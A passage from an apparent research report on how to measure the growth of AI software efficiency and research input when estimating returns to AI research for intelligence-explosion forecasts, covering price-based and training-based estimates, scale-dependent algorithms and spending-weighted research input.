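where P is the cost of running the benchmark, S is the score and t is the date. The logit transformation stretches scores near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. The coefficient b₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the largest sample has 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In their main results, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

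The cost of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, but some of that came from competition and cheaper hardware. The estimate therefore uses only open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. It also divides out the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold a year. The remaining gain is about threefold a year, or 3.22-fold on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

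This is close to the pretraining figure, though the agreement may be partly coincidence. The two estimates cover different years, and the price estimate depends heavily on the level of performance. Before the adjustments, costs fell 31-fold a year for the group of models that scored highest on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold for the group that scored lowest. The overall decline was also almost half as large when Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the cheapest for their score.

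The high end of that range probably applies to AI research, because research needs the most capable models. But Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers made models larger and had them reason for longer. A tenfold fall in the cost of running last year's best model increases the number of AI researchers only if that model could do the research.

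Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train it, either by training a small model for longer than usual or by distilling it from a larger one. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimate that every ten- to hundredfold increase in training compute cuts running compute roughly tenfold. When training budgets are growing, the resulting fall in prices looks like software progress. With a fixed stock of chips, the extra training would use up compute that could have run AI researchers.

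### Capability indices and the whole of training

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years before the best models answer nearly every question correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale that scores both old and new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach. Because the benchmarks test finished models, the index reflects some of the gains from post-training as well as those from pretraining.

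Ho, Denain and colleagues attribute 0.30 units of yearly growth on their scale to software and 0.27 to compute. These figures give a quick check on the size of the software gain. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. If fivefold growth in compute adds 0.27 units, then 0.30 units are worth

$$5^{0.30/0.27} \approx 6$$

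times as much compute. With fourfold growth, the answer is 4.7.

Their main estimate is also sixfold a year, with estimates for different model families ranging from twofold to 50-fold. An ordinary regression on the same kind of data gives 20-fold. Directly comparing the compute of models with similar scores gives tenfold, with individual comparisons ranging from twofold to 400-fold. The choice of statistical method therefore changes the central estimate by a factor of more than three.

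Other estimates that try to cover more than pretraining vary just as widely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured ability by the length of tasks AI can complete and estimated progress of about 3.5-fold a year, with an interval of roughly two- to 37-fold. Scher (2025) found a median of 16-fold. None of these estimates fully captures post-training, because developers publish very little about how much compute it takes.

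Ho's survey estimates a gain of around tenfold a year for all stages of training together, with an 80% interval from two- to 50-fold. This estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation. The pretraining estimates suggest several-fold a year, and nobody has measured well how much post-training adds. One of the few relevant figures comes from early reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Their gains on science and mathematics benchmarks were equivalent to a roughly tenfold reduction in training compute. That was the effect of introducing a new technique, so it is weak evidence about what post-training contributes every year.

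The threefold and tenfold figures need not conflict, because they cover different stages of training and different periods. Ho thinks progress may have sped up since the rise of post-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup came at about the time reasoning models appeared. A forecaster who thinks the recent pace will last should use a numerator well above three, but a tenfold figure is much less secure than the pretraining estimate it would replace.

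### Errors in training compute

All training-side estimates depend on knowing how much compute each model used. Developers mostly keep this secret, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the figures for models since 2024 as uncertain. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

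Overestimating the training compute of new models makes software progress look slower than it is. Suppose a well-documented older model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a new model matches its performance two years later. If outsiders estimate that the new model took 10²⁵ operations, they calculate a ninefold saving, or threefold a year. If it actually took a third of that, the saving is 27-fold, or 5.2-fold a year.

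An estimate of training compute could realistically be off by a factor of three. In the discussion on backslashN's page, Vladimir Nesov says he had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but he now thinks several of them took less than 10²⁶.

If compute estimates were off by the same factor every year, the errors would cancel out, because the calculation uses only the ratio between old and new models. Anthropic's disclosure therefore raises estimates of software progress only if outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models by more than that of earlier ones. That seems likely, since developers used to publish more about their training runs. Estimates from a fitted equation are harder to correct. If the same faulty compute figures are also used to estimate how strongly performance responds to compute, software progress could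 be either overestimated or underestimated.

The disclosure also covers only one company. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, part of the correction reflects Anthropic's lead over other developers rather than faster progress across the industry.

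### Which measure to use

Modeling AI researchers that run on fixed chips requires a measure of running efficiency at the level of ability that research demands. Forecasting when a developer could first train an AI of a given ability requires a measure of training efficiency across all stages, because the developer can reach that ability through either pretraining or post-training. Pretraining efficiency alone is best suited to studying the past. It has the longest record and a fairly stable definition, so it is the easiest to compare with a long series of research input.

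Most published values of r use training efficiency in place of running efficiency. This is a reasonable stopgap if the two improve at similar rates, as the estimates of 2.7- and 3.2-fold suggest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compromises by giving half the weight to the price-based estimate and a sixth to each of three training-side estimates, which yields 2.5-fold a year. One of the three training-side estimates is only about 1.1-fold a year because it excludes gains that depend on scale.

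The table below shows the value of r for each choice when research input grows by 0.86 log points a year, or 2.36-fold. This growth rate is the baseline in the same paper and is based on staff numbers at leading AI companies. The value of r is the natural logarithm of the yearly gain divided by 0.86.

| Measure | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | r at the ends of the published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
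| Pretraining compute, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 2.7-fold | 1.15 | 0.68 to 2.15 |
| The same, rounded as later work gives it | 3-fold | 1.28 | – |
| Running cost net of hardware (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2-fold | 1.36 | 0.50 to 2.22 |
| Length of tasks AI can complete (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) | 3.5-fold | 1.5 | 0.8 to 4.2 |
| Capability index, main method (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 6-fold | 2.1 | 0.8 to 4.5 |
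| All stages of training (Ho's 2026 survey) | 10-fold | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.5 |

Raising the yearly multiple of software progress from 3 to 10 slightly more than doubles r, from 1.28 to 2.68. r rises less than the multiple because it depends on the multiple's logarithm. In the survey, Ho expects this correction to raise estimates of r "several-fold", which is an overstatement unless the estimate of research input also changes.

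With this denominator, r exceeds 1 whenever efficiency grows more than 2.36-fold a year. Every central estimate in the table is above that rate, but every interval extends below it. The choice of measure has more effect on how sharply progress would accelerate than on whether r exceeds 1. In the simple model with λ at 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes 90% as long as the one before if r is 1.28, and 74% as long if r is 2.68.

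The table divides every measure by the same figure for research input, which makes r too high for some measures and too low for others. That figure describes hiring since late 2022, while the pretraining estimate covers 2012 to 2023. If research input grew more slowly in the earlier period, the value of r in the pretraining row is too low.

The tenfold figure covers a period closer to that of the hiring data, but it may not reflect steady growth. If progress sped up because research input began growing faster, efficiency has not yet caught up and the ratio understates r. The speedup could instead come from one unusually productive technique, such as reasoning training, in which case the ratio overstates r until those gains run out. A few years of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

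## Efficiency gains that depend on the size of the training run

Some innovations save a much larger proportion of compute in large training runs than in small ones, although estimates of software progress usually assume that the proportion is the same in every run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a new network design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If researchers discover the design while runs are small, measured efficiency keeps rising for years as developers make their runs larger, even without any further discovery.

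That makes r too high for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which chips are fixed and training runs can't grow much.

### Retraining the old designs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for these gains experimentally. A 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to trace that improvement to particular innovations.

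They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent. For each version they measured the compute needed to reach a fixed error on held-out text. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the complete modern design with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers began to replace in 2017. All the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would predict 21.7, so the innovations partly overlap. Adding published estimates for innovations they could not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

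Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the size of the training runs. They trained LSTMs, Transformers with 2017-style components and modern Transformers, all with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve of error against compute to each family. The two Transformer curves had nearly the same slope, so the newer components save about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM curve was flatter. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77, close to the 60 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

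A second change whose benefit depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. An influential rule from 2020 favoured bigger models, but the "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that model and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in the smaller runs used to derive the 2020 rule, but the newer rule's advantage grows in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas. They assumed that developers followed the older rule until 2022, though nobody knows whether many did.

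The table shows how Gundlach and colleagues divide the total gain at 2023 compute budgets. Each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain, because the individual gains multiply.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

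The total comes from the latest revision. The conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reported a 6,930-fold total gain, close to 90% of which depended on scale. The revision halved the total, and the scale-dependent share is now 88%.

### How far small runs can be trusted

The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 budget in the table is 1.3 × 10²². The estimate therefore extends a line across five orders of magnitude, a step that Anson Ho calls heroic in his survey for Epoch AI. Over that range, a small error in slope produces a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes 25% smaller or larger, the estimated total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

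The slopes also depend on how well each network is tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The gap between the two designs widens within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so it is much more certain that scale dependence exists than how large it is at the frontier.

Their assumptions about other innovations could be wrong in either direction. They assume that "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, saves a constant factor of two. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), cites studies that found savings of factors of seven and 20, and found that the saving grows with compute. He also cites evidence that filtering training data helps small runs but eventually harms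 large ones. Reinforcement learning probably works better at scale, since a model has to succeed at some tasks before a developer can reward it, but nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had considered changing slopes in an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), but they left them out of their main model because their fits put the effect close to zero. This is weak evidence against the later experiments, because newer models in a historical dataset also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to tell a better method from one that improves with size. Gundlach and colleagues could vary method and size separately in their experiments.

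### The choice of baseline

If savings depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout.

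Holding compute fixed at a low level has a similar effect. Using an earlier version of the results, Tillman reports that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. The doubling time lengthens from about seven months to 13, which would cut r by nearly half, from 1.28 (the value that corresponds to threefold yearly progress) to 0.69. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, so efficiency would rise much more slowly in a period without a comparable discovery.

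This correction is probably too large for a forecast. A software intelligence explosion would start with today's compute, and today's training runs use far more than 10¹⁸ operations. A forecast needs an estimate of how much compute new methods would save if runs stayed at their present size, which experiments with LSTMs can't provide.

### Two models of capability

Cunningham and colleagues use a pair of equations to show what is at stake. With C for capability and T for training compute, the usual assumption is that capability tracks effective compute:

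$$C = A \cdot T$$

For contrast, they propose an extreme form of scale dependence:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms have their full effect until A reaches T, and after that they have no effect until compute grows.

Suppose A and T both start at 1. Algorithms improve threefold every year, and training compute grows fourfold a year until year 3, when it stops growing.

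| Year | A | T | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 27 | 64 | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| 4 | 81 | 64 | 5,184 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 243 | 64 | 15,552 | 4,096 |

Up to year 3 the two models give the same results. A forecaster who calculated A by dividing capability by compute would find the same threefold yearly progress and the same r in both. From year 4 capability keeps tripling in the first model, but in the second it never exceeds 4,096, the square of T. If AI took over research in year 3 and improved algorithms a thousandfold overnight, capability would rise a thousandfold in the first model and 2.4-fold in the second.

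The second model allows so little further algorithmic progress here because compute is only 2.4 times ahead of algorithms when it stops growing. If it were a thousand times ahead, the two models would agree for about six more years. Efficiency gains also probably depend less on the size of the training run than the second equation implies, since the Transformer saved a good deal of compute even in very small runs. Cunningham and colleagues say the experiments show conclusively that the first equation is wrong. That seems right for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, but the experiments don't show how close current methods are to a limit set by compute.

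### Whether growing compute shaped the research

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why past scale dependence might not continue. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A company with a fixed amount of compute would have little reason to look for methods that help only in runs too large for it to carry out, and no way to check that they work. It might instead look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. AI researchers working with fixed compute could do the same. Economists call this "directed technical change", meaning that the direction of research depends on what is scarce.

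Ho accepts that such methods might exist but suspects they are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found more of them already. That objection is weaker if few people at the leading companies were looking. Even then, we would have no estimate of r for a search in this new direction, because past data describe a different kind of research and the new search could have higher or lower returns.

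Recent progress offers some support for the more optimistic view. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was probably the reason. The disclosure that several frontier Claude models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is consistent with this, though it doesn't include the compute used for their predecessors.

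Tillman adds that scale dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If larger runs make new kinds of improvement possible, an explosion that began after compute had grown further might include many improvements that are out of reach today. This is speculative, but it illustrates that a rate measured at one scale may be a poor guide to the rate at another.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson agrees that scale dependence lowers r but expects the reduction to be small, given how he thinks AI companies measure progress. All the numbers in his example are made up. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, and divides:

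$$\frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 3.3$$

To remove the effect of the larger run, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

This difference matters more the closer r is to 1. If research input grows by 0.86 log points a year, as in the previous section, a 3.3-fold gain gives an r of 1.40 and a 2.5-fold gain gives 1.07. The correction reduces r by almost a quarter and removes most of its margin above 1.

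But the invented numbers in Davidson's example are fairly pessimistic. They assume that tripling compute makes the new methods' advantage 1.33 times as large. The 63% yearly growth reported by Gundlach and colleagues implies a factor of about 1.46 for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The example therefore assumes that the gains from one ordinary year of research depend on scale about three-quarters as strongly as the gains from the most important architectural change of the decade. If the example used 1.46 instead, r would be 0.96.

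More frequent comparisons shrink the bias, because once a company includes an innovation in its baseline, further growth in compute no longer adds to that innovation's measured gain. If compute triples over a year, it grows by about 32% each quarter. With the scale dependence in Davidson's example, quarterly comparisons would overstate the year's total gain by about 7%, while the annual comparison overstates it by a third. The quarterly error would make r too high by less than 0.1.

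### Whether companies measure progress this way

Davidson says he is guessing about company practice. Published data partly support his guess. Cotra and Denain analyse OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, an average of about one every four months, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. Kaplan writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Both companies evidently track loss closely. But a record of each model's loss does not show what the previous methods would have achieved with the same compute, and neither company has said how often it makes that comparison.

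The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) offers a possible counterexample in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, in a model from around March 2026. If so, OpenAI went two years between full-scale comparisons of methods. It could have compared methods in smaller runs in the meantime, but those would have missed gains that appear only in large ones. The account relies partly on public remarks by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and gw presents it as likely, not established.

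A more serious limitation is that most published values of r rely on outside estimates rather than company measurements. One such estimate is the threefold yearly gain in pretraining, which comes from models released over more than a decade. Frequent comparisons inside companies do not correct these estimates. Davidson's argument applies mainly to figures such as the rumoured tenfold yearly gain, which he guesses companies calculate in the way he describes.

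A company could make the missing measurement with fairly little compute. In Davidson's example, training a model with the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale takes a third of the compute used to train the new model. He wants companies to publish such results, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) likewise argues for releasing the data that would settle the question. Without such results, a modeller could reasonably test a reduction in r of up to a quarter for figures based on yearly comparisons at the frontier, and of up to a half for figures based on the long pretraining record.

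## Choosing a measure of research input

The denominator of r is the growth rate of research input. The values of r given so far mostly use 0.86 log points a year (2.36-fold growth), which is roughly how fast leading AI companies have added staff. Staff numbers are only one possible measure, and they leave out people who work elsewhere, the chips that researchers use for experiments, and the AI systems that now do some of the research.

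### Papers and staff numbers

The number of papers or authors in a field is the easiest measure to extend into the past. Public databases go back decades and cover universities as well as companies. But AI companies don't publish much of their work, and fields use each other's ideas. For example, the Transformer relies on "residual connections", shortcuts between layers that researchers developed for image recognition. A count of language papers leaves out that earlier work, while a count of all AI papers includes a great deal that never affected language models. Neither count reflects how much computing power each project needed.

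Staff numbers are closer to the work that produces the best models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes its baseline from two estimates of staff growth, about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and about 2.4-fold a year at AI companies in general since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The paper allows for a range of 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold. In its simulations, knowing the true figure would remove only 11% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for the growth of efficiency. The 11% understates how much uncertainty comes from the denominator, because the range covers only the growth of research labour and not the choice between labour and other measures.

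Company headcounts also include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use staff figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for years between 2014 and 2024. The figures come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff. Total headcount still gives the correct growth rate for researchers if they remain a constant share of staff, but that share has probably fallen as companies built products and found customers. If total staff grow 2.4-fold a year while the research share falls from 70% to 40% over three years, the number of researchers grows only about twofold a year.

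### Why raw spending misleads

Research spending measures labor and compute in the same unit, but it changes with prices as well as quantities. A company's spending rises if it pays the same researchers 20% more and falls if it buys the same amount of computation for 30% less, though its research input is unchanged in both cases. In Whitfill and Wu's data, compute becomes much cheaper relative to wages, so the two price changes affect total spending in opposite directions.

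Adjusting for general inflation doesn't solve this, because consumer prices don't track researchers' pay or the cost of computation. In their study of research productivity, Bloom and colleagues divided spending by the pay of skilled workers to get an equivalent number of researchers. That is reasonable where salaries make up most of the budget, but in AI it amounts to assuming that chip prices rise at the same rate as researchers' pay.

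### The spending-weighted average

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research input from its parts. They assume that research input R depends on human researchers L, experimental compute E, and the compute K that runs AI researchers. The last of these is a form of inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model. Writing g for growth rates and ε for the elasticity of R to each input,

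$$g_R = \varepsilon_L g_L + \varepsilon_E g_E + \varepsilon_K g_K$$

Nobody can observe these elasticities directly, but a company's budget gives a clue to them. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will adjust its purchases until the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research. If X_i is the quantity of an input and p_i its price, this means

$$p_i = \mu \frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}$$

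where μ is the same for every input. Multiplying both sides by X_i gives the spending on that input. Its share of total spending is therefore

$$S_i = \frac{p_i X_i}{\sum_j p_j X_j} = \frac{X_i\,\partial R/\partial X_i}{\sum_j X_j\,\partial R/\partial X_j}$$

If doubling every input doubles R, the sum on the bottom right equals R, by a result known as Euler's theorem. The share then equals the elasticity. Assuming that R doubles in this way costs nothing, because R is an index without natural units and λ already allows for extra research adding proportionally less progress. The growth of research input is then an average of the growth of each input, weighted by spending:

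$$g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K$$

Total spending is the sum of price times quantity, so its growth is the weighted growth of prices plus the weighted growth of quantities. This gives an equivalent formula for a modeller who has data on spending and prices:

$$g_R = g_{\text{spending}} - \sum_i S_i\, g_{p_i}$$

Both versions assume that companies divide their budgets well among inputs. Cunningham and colleagues note that even when companies don't, the shares still reflect what they believe each input is worth. But if a shortage keeps a company from buying as many chips as it wants at the going price, it spends less on them than their value to research would justify, and chips' share of spending understates the elasticity.

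### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented but meant to be plausible. Growth is in log points a year so that the columns can be added. A value of 0.86 means 2.4-fold growth a year, 1.20 means 3.3-fold and 1.60 means fivefold.

| Input | Share of spending | Growth of quantity | Growth of price | Growth of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 30% | 0.86 | +0.20 | 1.06 |
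| Experimental compute | 65% | 1.20 | −0.30 | 0.90 |
| Compute to run AI researchers | 5% | 1.60 | −0.30 | 1.30 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 1.12 | −0.15 | 0.97 |

Research input grows by 1.12 log points, or 3.1-fold. Subtracting the change in prices from the growth of spending gives the same answer, since 0.97 − (−0.15) = 1.12.

Raw spending grows only 2.6-fold, so it understates the growth of input. Dividing spending by wages understates it further, giving 2.2-fold, while headcount gives 2.4-fold. These differences are large enough to affect r meaningfully. If software progress is threefold per year, r is 1.28 using headcount and 0.98 using the weighted average.

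Raw spending grows more slowly than research input in this example because most of the budget goes on compute, which is getting cheaper. If researchers' pay took up 80% of the budget and compute for experiments the other 20%, rising pay would outweigh falling compute prices, and spending would grow 0.10 log points a year faster than research input.

### What is known about the shares

The best evidence on experimental compute concerns OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute amortised over "multiple years". It assumed the amortisation period was two years and so counted $2 billion for research compute, for a total of about $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

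Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. Most of the money went to other work, such as experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research. The totals aren't fully reliable, because they come from documents shown to investors in September 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter.

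Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts before listing on the stock exchange. Final training runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments' share of compute is probably lower when measured in operations performed, since chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run.

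Whitfill and Wu had to estimate research compute with less information. They took a reported 1:3 ratio of research to training spending at OpenAI and applied it to every company and year, using the compute of published models as the training figure. This makes research compute a third as large as final training runs, whereas Epoch AI's estimate makes it more than nine times as large. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't affect growth rates, but assuming a fixed ratio does, because it makes estimated research compute grow exactly as fast as the compute of published training runs.

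Company accounts also give a rough split between people and compute. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year. Without final training runs, the split was about 70% experimental compute and 30% staff at both companies. The share for researchers is lower, since the staff figures cover all employees. At Anthropic, research compute cost about $4.1 billion in 2025, while staff and all other expenses apart from inference came to $2.9 billion. Compute, including final runs, was therefore at least 59% of its research spending.

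Growth in experimental compute is harder to measure because no company publishes figures for it over time. Cunningham and colleagues rely on an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. This is a weak substitute, since Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably isn't used by the leading developers. Global growth may also have slowed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

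The leading companies have expanded faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures include compute used to serve customers, so research compute may have grown more slowly. But if the price of compute falls 26% a year, tripling spending buys about four times as much compute.

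In their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues set the growth of both staff and experimental compute at threefold a year. Because the two rates are equal, the shares don't affect the weighted average. They leave out the compute that runs AI researchers, reasoning that its share is probably still low and that their estimate of software progress dates from 2024.

### AI agents as a research input

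That omission is becoming harder to defend. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6*, its July 2026 announcement of a new model, that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the share itself, but it must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. Internal use of agents, measured in tokens, rose about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI cautions that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

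Cunningham and colleagues infer from the 100-fold rise that research input is now growing much faster, but their formula does not quite support this. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 units of research compute and uses 2 of them to run coding agents. Six months later it has 1,700 units and uses 340 for agents. Compute for agents has grown 170-fold, but compute for everything else has grown only 1.36-fold, from 998 to 1,360. Because a chip costs the same to run for either purpose, the spending-weighted growth of the two equals the growth of total compute, which is 1.7-fold. Moving compute from experiments to agents does not by itself increase research input if the company was already dividing its compute well.

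The rise is still a reason to distrust older estimates, because a company would be unlikely to make such a shift unless agents had become more useful. The formula includes the compute that agents use, but not improvements in what they do with it. In the example, agents begin with 0.2% of research compute, so doubling the work they get out of each unit would barely affect total research input. By the end they use 20% of research compute, which is 14% of the whole research budget if compute makes up 70% of it. The same doubling would then add about 0.10 log points to research input. Cunningham and colleagues cover this effect with a separate term for AI capabilities, but they have almost no data to estimate it with.

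Headcount is an even worse measure because it leaves out AI labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. If a day of agent work is worth a tenth of a human day, OpenAI's research labour in mid-August was 31% larger than its headcount implied, and if it is worth half a human day, about two and a half times as large.

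If agents contributed little in January, they added between 0.27 and 0.94 log points to labour input in under eight months, compared with about 0.86 from a full year of hiring. Nobody has measured how much a day of agent work adds to labour input. Humans still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The cost of these agents is no longer trivial either. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

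Older estimates of input growth can still describe the years they cover, but extending them into 2026 is unreliable even if hiring continues at the same pace. The ratio of software growth to input growth equals r only under balanced growth, and growth is no longer balanced when a large new source of research labour appears within a year.

### One company or the whole field

The estimate of threefold yearly progress in pretraining comes from models built by many developers, while OpenAI's headcount covers only one of them. A company that hires from competitors and universities raises its headcount without adding anyone to the field. Research input therefore tends to grow more slowly across the whole field than at its fastest-growing companies, so using a field-wide measure gives a higher r.

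Suppose the leading companies employ 1,000 researchers and another 9,000 work elsewhere. If the first group grows 2.4-fold in a year and the second 1.2-fold, the total grows only 1.3-fold, from 10,000 to 13,200. But outside researchers arguably contribute less to frontier models, since most of them can't test their ideas at that scale. If each counts for a tenth as much as a researcher at a leading company, total input grows 1.8-fold. The result depends heavily on this weight, and there is little evidence on what it should be.

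Ideas also move between companies. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from publications, rumours or the outputs of better models. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to learn from their outputs. MiniMax spends a larger share of its research compute on final training runs than OpenAI, which fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

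Omitting outside research from a measure of a company's research input biases the estimate of r if outside research grows at a different rate from the company's own. If the two grow at the same rate, the omission lowers the measured level of input but not its growth rate. Different rates are likely for a young company that expands much faster than the field whose ideas it borrows.

### Researcher quality and delays

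Headcount gives every researcher equal weight. If a company hires its best people first and average quality then falls by 10% a year, headcount growth of 0.86 log points amounts to growth of only 0.75 in research labour. Weighting people by pay would help, but pay can rise either because researchers are better or because companies are competing for the same people. In the worked example, pay rises by 0.20 log points, all counted as a price increase. If the rise entirely reflected better researchers, research input would grow by 1.18 log points instead of 1.12. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately.

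Research also takes time to show up in a finished model. Denain and Wu allow for this by matching compute spending with models released one quarter later. A delay doesn't affect the estimate of r while input grows steadily, because last year's input was growing at the same rate as this year's, but it does when growth has recently changed. Suppose research input grew 1.4-fold a year until the end of 2022 and 2.36-fold a year afterwards, and results take a year to appear. The software progress of 2023 and 2024 then reflects the research of 2022 and 2023, when input grew about 1.8-fold a year on average. Dividing by the 2.36-fold growth of 2023 and 2024 would make the estimate of r too low.

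### The starting stock of past research

The last choice arises because r depends on cumulative research input, while most data show input per year. The two grow at the same rate only after yearly input has grown steadily for some time. If input starts at R₀ and grows at rate g, and Q₀ is the research already accumulated by then, the total after t years is

$$Q(t) = Q_0 + \frac{R_0}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

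and it grows at the rate

$$g_Q = \frac{R_0\,e^{gt}}{Q(t)}$$

This rate approaches g as new research comes to dominate the total. The table shows how long that takes when yearly input grows by 0.86 log points. The starting stock is measured in years of research at the initial rate.

| Years of steady growth | Growth of the total, no starting stock | Growth of the total, 3-year stock | Growth of the total, 10-year stock |
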